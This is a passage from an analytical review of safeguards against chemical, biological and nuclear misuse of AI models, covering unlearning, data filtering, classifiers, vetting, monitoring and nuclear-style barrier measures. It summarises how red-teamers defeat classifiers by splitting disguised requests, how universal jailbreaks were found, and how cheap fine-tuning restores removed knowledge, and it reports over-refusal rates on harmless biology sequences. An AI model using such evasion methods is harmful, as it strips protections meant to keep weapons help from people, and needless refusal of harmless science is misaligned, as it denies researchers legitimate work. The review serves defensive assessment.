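Both methods require training a new model. Jin and colleagues, at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tried to move knowledge that an existing model had learned. They worked with mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. Their method, REX, adds new experts, trains the model to use them for dangerous text, and then removes them. It then applies a light round of RMU to suppress the dangerous knowledge that remains.

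The table shows WMDP-Bio scores for the three models they tested. Guessing would score 25%.

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83% | 83% | 79% |
| RMU alone | 44% | 37% | 29% |
| RMU alone, then ordinary fine-tuning | 78% | 82% | 61% |
| REX | 32% | 30% | 34% |
| REX, fine-tuned before the final cut | 43% | 55% | 41% |
| REX, fine-tuned after the cut | 63% | 65% | 56% |

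Jin and colleagues emphasise the result for fine-tuning before the final cut. The developer trains the complete model, the new experts absorb most of what it learns about the dangerous subject, and the developer removes them just before release. People who download the public version don't have those experts, so fine-tuning after the cut is closer to what they would do. That raises the scores to between 56% and 65%, even though the training data contains no life science. Cutting out the experts without the RMU step left scores of 63% to 70%, which suggests that much of the knowledge never moved into them. REX still did better than unlearning alone, but it falls well short of producing a model that never learned the subject.

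### Biological design models

Researchers use some AI models of proteins and genomes to predict, for example, how a mutation will change a protein. Developers usually release the weights of these models, and their main safeguard has been leaving sensitive data out of training. Maiwald and colleagues note that the developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and that the open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

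One test of this safeguard compared protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on data with viral proteins either included or filtered out. The filtered models were worse at tasks involving viral proteins and about as good at the rest. The difference grew with model size, and the filtered models improved only about a third as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Most of the loss in performance was on a single family of viruses, and there was almost none on some others.

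Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance, for less than $80 of computing time. Most of the relevant data is public, so an attacker would have little difficulty finding it. O'Brien and colleagues hope that finding such data will be harder with language models. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself and that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary. They see some promise in controlling data, because their models mostly had to be trained on a family of viruses to become good at it.

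The study trained each model only once and used a single design. Its tests also measure skill with viral proteins, and nobody has yet worked out how that skill relates to the ability to cause harm.

### The argument from inability

Developers sometimes set out a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. One kind of safety case rests on inability: the model is safe enough because it can't do the dangerous thing. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering could support such arguments for hosted models too, since jailbreaks sometimes get past the safeguards around them. The argument for preferring inability to refusal has four premises:

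1. A refusal leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights, where a jailbreak or a little fine-tuning can reach it.
2. A model that lacks the knowledge can't reveal it, whatever anyone asks.
3. Tests can show that a model lacks the knowledge.
4. Putting missing knowledge into a model is harder than removing a refusal.

If all four are true, evidence that a capability is absent is stronger evidence of safety than evidence that the model refuses.

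There is little dispute that refusals leave knowledge within reach, as the TamperBench results showed.

A model may be able to work out dangerous knowledge that was filtered out of its training data. Casper and colleagues ask whether dangerous abilities could emerge from harmless data that passes a filter, since language models are surprisingly good at inferring general knowledge from scattered pieces. In a modest example, Maiwald and colleagues found that further training on measurements of non-viral proteins alone restored part of their filtered model's lost skill with viral ones. A model that reasons well or can look things up may need even less built-in knowledge. O'Brien, the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, has argued in an online post that aggressive filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

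The least certain part of the argument is whether tests can show that knowledge is absent. Nearly all the evidence comes from stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as medicine, Spanish or harmless biology questions. A low score on a stand-in shows that the method can remove something, but a developer would still have to show that it removed the knowledge an attacker needs. Scores can also mislead, because a model may do well by picking the longest answer, or badly because of an unlearning method that ordinary fine-tuning will undo. Testing whether the knowledge can be restored makes the evidence much stronger, but not conclusive.

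Adding knowledge to a model appears to be harder than removing a refusal, but perhaps not hard enough to stop a determined person. The nearest nuclear counterpart to a filtered model is low-enriched uranium, which takes a large industrial plant to turn into weapons material. Restoring what was filtered out of a model takes data and some computing power, and both were easy to get for the protein models.

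If a dangerous capability is still missing after a serious attempt to restore it, that is better evidence of misuse resistance than a refusal, particularly for an open-weight model. But it doesn't show that the model would be useless to someone who already has the right papers, or that nobody could retrain it.

Removal also harms legitimate science, which the argument leaves out. When Jin and colleagues removed biology knowledge with REX, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of the loss on a general knowledge test, but only 15% of the questions. Intern-S2 scored 68% in those subjects after REX, compared with 86% after unlearning alone. Medical students and vaccine researchers would notice a loss of that size. Token filtering did less damage to related areas of biology, but Anthropic warns that some dangerous abilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that no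 method can separate them cleanly.

A developer can keep a complete version of the model for people with a legitimate need for the missing capability. Removable modules are meant to make this affordable. The developer then has to decide who those people are and keep the complete version from everyone else.

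## Controls on access and use

To offer a complete version of a model to some people and a restricted version to everyone else, a developer has to run the model on its own servers. It can then add deployment controls, which are safeguards around a hosted model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists the controls the company uses against chemical and biological misuse, including real-time classifiers, limits on who can be exempt from them, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, rapid response plans and security for the weights. Anthropic believes these controls make the risk of catastrophe low, "but still not negligible".

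All of these controls are extrinsic if the system under assessment is the weights. Each does a different job and leaves different gaps.

| Control | Main effect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Prevent answers they recognise as dangerous and delay people looking for a way round | Disguised requests |
| User vetting | Prevents strangers from using the least restricted version | Approved users with bad intentions |
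| Account monitoring | Detects suspicious patterns of use | Misuse that looks like ordinary work |
| Response to misuse | Delays known offenders and closes weaknesses | People who switch to another account or model |
| Weight security | Prevents or delays theft of the model | Very capable attackers and insiders |
| Staged release | Delays wide access while defenders prepare | Similar models from other developers |

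### Classifiers on requests and answers

Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers used one classifier to read the user's request and another to read the model's answer. They refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which limited their use. Testers got past them by disguising requests or answers so that each looked harmless alone, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The disguises also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one method and to 32% with another.

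The team replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together while the model is writing the answer. They then built a two-stage version that needs less compute. They paid people to try to get detailed answers from each system to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions and each answer was at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

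| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| First two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |

The newer systems had about half as many vulnerabilities per query, but the counts are small. If the exchange classifier had been no better than the older pair, testers would still have found two or fewer vulnerabilities about a fifth of the time. The team also changed the rewards and questions before testing the two-stage system, so that comparison is only approximate.

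The final system starts with a linear probe, a simple formula that checks the model's internal activity for signs of harmful content. This takes very little extra computation because the model has already done most of the work. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because it only passes exchanges on and doesn't refuse them.

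This system used about one-fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier, which had used 50% more than the older pair. If the older pair increased total computation by 23%, the final system would increase it by a little under 1%. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the first classifiers.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that reliably gets detailed answers to all the target questions. However, Cunningham and colleagues disclose that specialists outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the first two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The newer result is therefore good evidence that finding one would take a lot of effort, but weaker evidence that none exists.

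### False alarms for biologists

Even if the rate is 0.05% across all traffic, it can be much higher for a small group of users, because most people never ask about pathogens. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, including many that were very probably harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that blocking so broadly let the company release the model for other work while it improved the classifier. Blocked questions go to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, so a user whose harmless question is blocked usually gets a weaker answer instead of no answer.

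In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it, reducing these switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. The company says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it does not report how often the classifier misses them.

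Tests by outsiders give some idea of how much models differ. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often three Claude models refused to engage with the sequences of toxins and of harmless molecules:

| Model | Toxins refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% |

Sonnet 5 refused slightly more toxins than Opus 4.8, but more than five times as many harmless sequences. The difference would matter most in ordinary use, where toxins are rare. If 1% of sequences were toxins, about one in ten of Opus 4.8's refusals would involve a toxin, compared with about one in 46 of Sonnet 5's. *BioFirewall* cautions that a refusal doesn't prove the model recognised a particular danger, because it may be avoiding the subject.

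The share of questions that a model answers can change after its release. SecureBio repeatedly gives models 542 questions written by specialists, some hazardous and some harmless. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that most models changed little between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. An assessor who relied on figures from the model's launch would have missed this increase.

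### The classifier for nuclear topics

A private company can't easily decide which nuclear questions are dangerous, because much of the knowledge needed is classified. Staff at the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of indicators to distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic could use, and the company built a classifier from it.

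Because NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, they tested the classifier on synthetic prompts that Anthropic generated from NNSA's examples. There were more than 300 of these prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked the results, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

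In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The prompts it missed were therefore 5.2% of the concerning ones and 3.8% of the total, so about 73% of all the prompts were concerning (3.8/5.2). A classifier that flagged every prompt would have been right about 73% of the time.

The classifier raised no false alarms, but the test included too few harmless prompts to rule out a significant false alarm rate. If there were 300 prompts in total, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags almost 4% of harmless prompts could still pass all 80. Even a 1% rate could matter. If users have 100,000 conversations about nuclear topics and 100 of them are concerning, the classifier would catch about 95 of those and wrongly flag about 1,000 others.

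The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a portion of Claude's real traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test questions from Anthropic's red team, whose members didn't know it was running.

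A more basic doubt is whether the risk model behind the classifier is right. The announcement doesn't list NNSA's indicators, so outsiders can't check which questions the agency considers dangerous or why. NNSA also supplied the indicators, provided the examples and checked the labels for the test, so a high score mainly shows that the classifier's labels match NNSA's, not that the conversations it flags would help someone build a weapon.

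Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, note that specialists generally consider access to nuclear material the main obstacle for a terrorist group. After meetings between AI developers and nuclear security experts, they concluded that AI would probably help such a group most with choosing a weakly protected site and planning an attack on it. Some of the experts pointed out that older software could also search large amounts of data, and they were unsure how much the newest models would add. A classifier that flags only questions about weapon design could miss questions about choosing or attacking a site.

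### Vetting and staged release

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is open only to people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. For an earlier exemption from its classifiers, Anthropic manually checked whether an organisation was legitimate, followed the company's policies and had adequate information security.

This arrangement lets a developer use strict classifiers without denying the model to every specialist. It may hinder other scientists very little. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives results for a later pair of models on a test of scientific computing tasks. The public version scored 74.6% and the vetted version 75.3%. The gap came from tasks that the safeguards interrupted.

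Vetting can confirm that someone works for a real laboratory, but not what they intend to do there. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). A check on professional credentials alone might well have approved them. Assessors may also scrutinise vetted users less. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers have concentrated their evaluations on the standard public service and covered trusted access programmes less consistently.

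Staged release gives defenders time to fix weaknesses before attackers can use the same abilities. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its large increase in capabilities, and gave it to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. It later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, and then released Fable models with safeguards to the public.

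A developer can also reverse a stage. Anthropic made Mythos 5 unavailable because of export controls, then restored access for a set of American organisations after the US government approved.

### Monitoring and response

A classifier judges one exchange or a few at a time, while account monitoring can reveal a pattern that no single request would show, such as a customer slowly assembling the parts of an attack. Anthropic's September threat report (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. For each case, the company's investigators tried to judge how much AI had increased the speed, scale and depth of the harm.

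Monitoring requires records, which some customers don't want a developer to keep. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default. It plans to let some businesses store the records on their own systems, where automated checks would still run.

A developer that finds misuse can block the activity, close the account, correct the weakness or restrict the model. How well this works depends largely on how soon the developer notices. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that contractors had exploited a flaw to use models they weren't authorized to use. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of finding out, but the flaw had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks the contractors could reach Mythos Preview without biology classifiers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

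The same article describes a much longer failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on conversations between its models and outside workers hired through other companies to talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. An internal setting had turned off both blocking and logging, so the monitoring system had no flagged conversations to review.

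Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the workers had written. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but nearly all came from the company's own teams or deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. However, it now thinks other such gaps are more likely to exist, and it raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low", The Next Web reports.

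The public knows about these failures because Anthropic disclosed them. GovAI warns that regulators have a limited view of how developers monitor and respond to biological risks. Gounder objects that Anthropic's decision to block the five scientists was voluntary and not backed by legal safeguards.

All the other controls depend on keeping the weights secure, since none of them would apply to a stolen copy. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, so a developer has a lot to defend against.

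### Linking effort to risk

Red-team results show how hard testers found it to defeat a safeguard, but not whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) connects these results to a judgment about acceptable risk. It describes a hypothetical developer that wants to show its hosted model adds less than a fixed amount of expected harm.

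The developer first evaluates the safeguards:

1. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm.
2. A red team tries to get useful answers, and the developer records how many requests each person fulfils as they spend more time on evasion.
3. The developer adds time for controls it tested separately, then extends the results to longer efforts.

Account bans, for example, are tested separately. Constant bans would disrupt the main experiment, so red-teamers keep their accounts but receive a time penalty whenever the system would have banned them. Another team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Detection therefore counts as lost time, whereas the Generation IV method measures detection and time separately.

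Next, the developer estimates how the extra time changes the expected harm. In the model by Clymer and colleagues, the risk in any situation is:

R = *a* × D × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. Safeguards change *p*. If an attacker fulfils Q requests a day without safeguards, and evading the safeguards for *r* requests takes E(*r*) days, then:

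*p*(with safeguards, after *r*/Q + E(*r*) days) = *p*(without safeguards, after *r*/Q days)

The attacker makes the same progress but takes longer. The model's contribution to risk is the difference between R with the guarded model available and R without it.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack that requires 200 answers from the model. Without safeguards, they get ten answers a day and need 20 days. Half are willing to spend that long, and 2% of those who get all the answers succeed, so there is 100 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 1 successful attack a year. The red team finds that evading the safeguards adds 40 days. If only 5% of attackers would persist for 60 days, the expected number of successful attacks falls to 100 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1 a year. If 0.05 a year would have succeeded without the model, the model adds 0.05 with safeguards and would add 0.95 without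 them.

The result depends heavily on how persistent attackers are. If 15% of attackers, rather than 5%, would continue for 60 days, there would be 0.3 successful attacks a year. The guarded model would then add 0.25 a year, five times as much as before, with the same safeguards and red-team results. A developer can measure the time its red team needs, but it has to ask experts how long a would-be attacker would keep trying.

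### The evidence a safety case needs

To rely on this argument, a developer needs evidence for a series of claims:

- The model can't push risk above the limit by any route outside the study.
- The test requests represent what people following the chosen route would ask.
- The red team is more skilled than the expected attackers, has at least the same resources, and earns more by succeeding.
- The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in use, and the model behaves the same way in both settings.
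- The estimates of attackers' numbers, persistence and chances of success lean towards overstating the risk.
- The safeguards will stay in place, and the developer can correct a problem before the risk passes the limit.

Much of this evidence is expert judgement, which Clymer and colleagues use in their example to support the choice of route, the test requests and most of the numbers in the risk model.

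The time needed to defeat a safeguard can also fall suddenly. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, the only universal jailbreak for the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find, but anyone who received it could have skipped most of that work. The safety case therefore calls for the red team to keep searching after release, including for jailbreaks that others share or sell. If the estimated risk is heading above the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, risk took three months to pass the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so one month would be fast enough. That result depends on the settings the team chose, and a month would be too long for an attack that takes only days.

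The claim that safeguards will stay in place looks weaker after Anthropic's experience with its contractors. The example supports this claim with the developer's commitments and the judgement that no outsider is likely to remove the safeguards. At Anthropic, an internal setting was enough to remove them, and the gap in protection lasted eleven months. A convincing case would need regular checks that the classifiers are running on every route to the model.

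The example covers only novices with less than $30,000 and little relevant experience, not states or trained specialists. Clymer and colleagues describe their risk model as simple and its inputs as highly uncertain. They also expect the method to be harder to apply to harms with many possible routes. A developer can make every estimate cautious, but too much caution may cause constant alarms about a reasonably safe model.

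### What the controls are worth beside open-weight models

Deployment controls protect only the models they are applied to. If an equally capable open-weight model is available, someone blocked by a classifier can download that model instead and remove its safeguards.

The safety case starts from the risk that would exist without the hosted model, including the risk from other models. In the invented example, the safeguards reduced the expected number of attacks from 1 to 0.1 a year. Suppose an open-weight model would now lead to an expected 0.8 attacks a year whatever the developer does. Attackers blocked by the hosted model can switch to the open one, so the hosted model's safeguards can prevent at most 0.2 attacks a year, compared with 0.9 before. A developer could then argue that even an unguarded model adds little risk, although the total risk has risen sharply.

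Hosted controls may be losing their value. CFG points out that one company can freely publish, often with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Lackner and Kara conclude that the burden will fall disproportionately on those who protect nuclear sites, partly because people can easily disable the safeguards on open-weight models. Meanwhile, legitimate biologists contend with false alarms every day, and they may be the main people the controls still affect if determined attackers have moved elsewhere.

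The strongest reply is that hosted models usually reach a new level of ability first, so controls on them can keep that ability from most people who would misuse it until open-weight models catch up. CFG cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. More recent estimates are towards the shorter end of that range. Defenders can use the delay to repair software, improve checks on suppliers or strengthen security at nuclear sites, but only if they know which abilities to expect and act on that knowledge.

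The case for access controls is much stronger for new abilities than for old ones. Once open-weight models can give a novice as much help with a known weapon as a closed model can, a classifier that blocks this help in the closed model prevents little misuse. The classifier may still be valuable against more advanced dangers, such as the design of new weapons. Developers could therefore relax some controls as open models catch up and concentrate on what only their newest models can do. They would first need to test whether the open models give equally useful help with a weapon, because similar scores on a general benchmark don't show this.

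Convenience also matters, because a large open-weight model requires computing power and some skill to run, while a hosted one needs only an account. Anthropic's threat report shows that people kept trying to misuse hosted models in 2026, when they could have downloaded open-weight ones. They included spyware vendors and state-sponsored groups, according to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO, so even fairly capable actors don't always switch. But a developer sees only the people who use its own service, so it can't tell how many others had already chosen an open-weight model, or how many of those it banned later downloaded one.

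Hosted controls also let a developer learn from blocked requests which kinds of misuse people are attempting, and the developer may be able to warn others. If someone attempts the same misuse with a downloaded open-weight model, the first sign may be a suspicious purchase or the attack itself.

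## How well the nuclear measures fit AI safeguards

AI researchers have published many figures on safeguards, including training steps, dollars, hours of red-teaming and false-alarm rates. Most of these figures resemble one of the six Generation IV measures, though the researchers did not have those measures in mind.

| Generation IV measure | Closest published AI quantity | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|
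| Technical difficulty | Skill of the people who defeated a safeguard | Few studies count how often less skilled people fail |
| Cost | Computing cost of fine-tuning | Usually leaves out data and labour |
| Time | Hours of red-teaming, or number of training steps | Covers work on the model, not the whole route to harm |
| Material type | Altered model's scores on tests of dangerous ability | The tests use stand-ins for the real task |
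| Detection probability | Share of harmful requests that a classifier catches | Exists only for hosted models |
| Detection resource efficiency | False alarms and the computing cost of filters | Seldom includes reviewers' time |

### Expertise

Technical difficulty is the chance that an actor fails because the work is too hard. To estimate it, researchers would have to give people of known skill the same task and count the failures. Tampering studies rarely do this. They usually show that a team of specialists succeeded, which is weak evidence of how often a beginner would fail.

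Threat models describe who might try to misuse a model, but not how likely they are to succeed. Tse and colleagues, for example, distinguish four groups. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single server. Professional teams can fully retrain a model and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data and computing power comparable to an AI developer's. In a Generation IV assessment, these descriptions would form part of the threat definition, and the analyst would still have to estimate how likely each group is to fail.

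The groups are also less separate than states. If a professional team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the modified model, an ordinary user only has to download it, whereas a government that obtains another country's centrifuge design still needs a factory and trained staff. An assessor of an open-weight model would therefore have to consider the most skilled person willing to share the work, even when studying the threat from beginners.

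The skill needed to remove safeguards is a barrier until someone shares it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the ability or the incentive to remove them, and that the concern is with highly motivated people.

The Generation IV International Forum working group expects technical difficulty to "relax over time" because the adversary keeps learning. With AI, the difficulty can fall even if the adversary learns nothing, because AI agents can do a growing share of the engineering that fine-tuning requires. A reactor designer has to allow for a state's progress over decades, whereas an estimate of difficulty for an open-weight model may be obsolete within a year.

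### Cost, and how fast it falls

The working group divides a pathway's cost by the state's military budget. AI researchers usually report only the dollar amount, which varies enormously. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning a model on ten examples, for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service, could undermine its refusals. In its tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker who had perhaps several million dollars and wanted to add new abilities as well as remove refusals.

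The cost of restoring knowledge that a developer filtered out lies between these amounts. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* ran for 10,000 training steps on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which by a rough estimate would cost about $200 in computing. Casper and colleagues suggest that thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. Neither figure includes the cost of collecting the data.

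A developer might want a safeguard that costs at least $10,000 to undo and still costs that much three years later, when other defences may be ready. Computing gets cheaper in the meantime. If costs fall by a factor of *f* each year, a barrier that must still be worth B dollars after *n* years has to be worth B × *fⁿ* today. For B = $10,000 and *n* = 3:

| Assumed source of the fall in cost | Yearly factor | Cost to undo needed today |
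|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware only | 1.4 | About $27,000 |
| Hardware and threefold algorithmic gains | 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 | About $740,000 |
| Hardware and sixfold algorithmic gains | 1.4 × 6 = 8.4 | About $5.9 million |

Algorithmic gains are improvements in training methods that let a developer reach the same ability with less computing. The threefold figure is an earlier estimate from the research group Epoch AI. The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combined results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. Its estimates ranged from no gain to a factor of 50 a year, largely because the effect of extra computing could be measured in only three families of models. At a factor of 50, the safeguard would have to cost $3.4 billion to undo today.

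A safeguard that costs $200 to undo would have to become about 140 times as expensive to undo even on the hardware-only assumption, and about 3,700 times as expensive with threefold algorithmic gains as well.

However, the lower two rows of the table probably exaggerate how fast the cost of altering a particular model falls. Estimates of algorithmic progress describe the computing needed to train a new model. A model that is already public keeps its design, so better designs for new models don't make it cheaper to fine-tune. Cheaper hardware does, and better fine-tuning methods may too.

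Algorithmic gains matter more for training an equivalent model from scratch. The cost of doing so limits what any safeguard can achieve, because an attacker has no reason to spend more on altering a model than on building one. Training the genome model Evo 2 cost an estimated $10 million. If that cost falls by a factor of 4.2 a year, it will drop below $100,000 in a little over three years, and even a perfect safeguard on Evo 2 could then force an attacker to spend no more than that. With cheaper hardware alone, the same fall would take almost 14 years. Both projections assume a steady trend, though algorithmic progress partly comes in jumps.

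A new attack can also lower the cost suddenly. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found that a cheap preparatory step let the filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* learn the filtered subject about as quickly as the unfiltered model did. The step needs no extra data and leaves the model's answers unchanged. After 293 training steps, both models answered about 69% of the training questions correctly. On new questions, the filtered model still scored lower, at 54% compared with 60%, but these are averages of three runs that varied by several points.

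Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance to tampering. Their runs were much shorter than the longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance*, so they do not show how the two models would compare after thousands of steps. Given their results, $200 still seems an unreliable starting point for any projection, and possibly too high.

The starting figure also comes from a fairly small model. If a larger model needs the same amount of fine-tuning data, the computing cost rises in proportion to its size. The $200 would become about $2,000 for a 70-billion-parameter model and $20,000 for a 700-billion-parameter model, still less than the $27,000 in the most favourable row. For the 70-billion-parameter model to reach $27,000, the cost would have to rise slightly faster than the square of the model's size. Experiments on filtering have given conflicting results on whether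 larger models are relatively easier or harder to restore, and none used models of this size.

Dividing these figures by the attacker's budget, as nuclear analysts do, would make them more informative. Clymer and colleagues consider novices with less than $30,000, and a $10,000 barrier would use up at least a third of that. The same barrier would probably not deter a group that can already pay for a laboratory, since the laboratory work may well cost much more than the computing.

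For a hosted model, the cost of defeating a safeguard may be the price of a working jailbreak. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, a hypothetical developer buys jailbreaks on black markets if they become cheap enough for a novice to afford. A market price would include the cost of the seller's expertise, which estimates of computing cost leave out.

### Time

The Generation IV example categories for time range from under three months to over 30 years. Removing a model's refusals may take minutes, so every published attack would fall into the shortest category. Analysts can choose other ranges, but deciding which work to count is a more serious difficulty.

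The nuclear measure covers the time for the whole route to usable material, while AI researchers usually time only the defeat of the safeguard. Suppose a biological project takes a year of laboratory work and removing the safeguards takes two days. A better safeguard that takes four days to remove would lengthen the project by about half a percent. The same two extra days would seriously delay a cyberattack that otherwise takes three days, yet the published figure could be identical in both cases.

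Clymer and colleagues come closer to the nuclear measure. They count an effort as a misuse attempt only if a person spends more than two weeks on it, and they relate the total time spent on an attempt to its chance of success. Theirs is one of the few published methods that connect work on the model with work outside it.

Delay is useful in the nuclear field partly because it gives other governments time to respond. The IAEA plans its checks around how quickly a state could convert each material for use in a weapon. It verifies fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium about once a month and low-enriched uranium about once a year. Nobody makes such checks on a downloaded model, so no one may know that an attempt has begun. If so, defenders have no particular reason to act during the extra month a safeguard takes to defeat, though the delay may still discourage an impatient attacker.

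### Quality of the restored capability

Material type ranks what the state ends up with at the end of a pathway. The counterpart for an AI model is its capability after someone has defeated its safeguards. Tse and colleagues want developers of open-weight models to test the maximum dangerous capability that a well-resourced actor could extract, whereas the developer of a hosted model can assess the system as customers will use it. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, testers score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer).

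In both fields, a poorer product can create more work for the actor later. Someone whose tampering has damaged a model may have to spend time checking its answers, and a novice may not be able to tell which ones are wrong. An assessor would need to consider the product's quality together with the actor's expertise.

The nuclear ranking is more stable than AI scores because it rests on physical properties, though specialists dispute where some of the boundaries should lie. AI scores mostly come from tests that use harmless stand-ins, and these tests become too easy as models improve.

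The value of partial success also differs between nuclear weapons and AI. AI Frontiers points out that even an old, unsophisticated nuclear weapon greatly changes a country's position, whereas the value of AI grows gradually with performance. A model that recovers half of a missing ability might therefore help with some harmful tasks and be useless for others, so a single quality rating could mislead. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that removing safeguards adds more dangerous ability to larger models. If so, attackers have the most reason to alter the largest models, which are also the most expensive to alter.

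### Detection when safeguards fail together

For a hosted model, the published figure closest to detection probability is the share of harmful requests that a classifier catches. An assessor can't put this figure directly into the Generation IV formula, which assumes that detections are independent of each other.

Suppose a pathway requires ten answers and a classifier misses 5% of harmful requests. If the misses were independent, the chance of getting all ten requests through would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. But a person who finds a disguise that works will use it again, and if a disguise that works once always works, the chance is 5%.

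Developers also use several safeguards on the same request, on the principle of defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, in which an accident happens only when the holes line up. For two layers, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the chance that both miss the same request:

P = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

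Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the layers' individual miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If ρ is zero, the probability that both layers miss is *p*₁*p*₂.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how far real layers depart from independent failure. The layers checked actions proposed by AI agents, such as deleting a database, and the test included 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two AI models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of these. If they had failed independently, both would have missed the same 1.1% of actions, but both missed 5.2%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. Pairing one of the judges with a set of fixed rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the pair missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if they failed independently.

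Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

*n* = ln P / ln *g*

P is the rate at which all the layers miss together, and *g* is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. The two judges were worth about 1.3 layers, while the rules and the judge were worth about two. A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to what it added. Extra rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed.

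These results come from a fixed set of actions, and no attacker tried to get around the layers. The rules missed 53% of one set of less familiar actions. An attacker who knew the rules could evade them even more often, so the rules and judges might not remain nearly independent when someone is deliberately trying to evade them.

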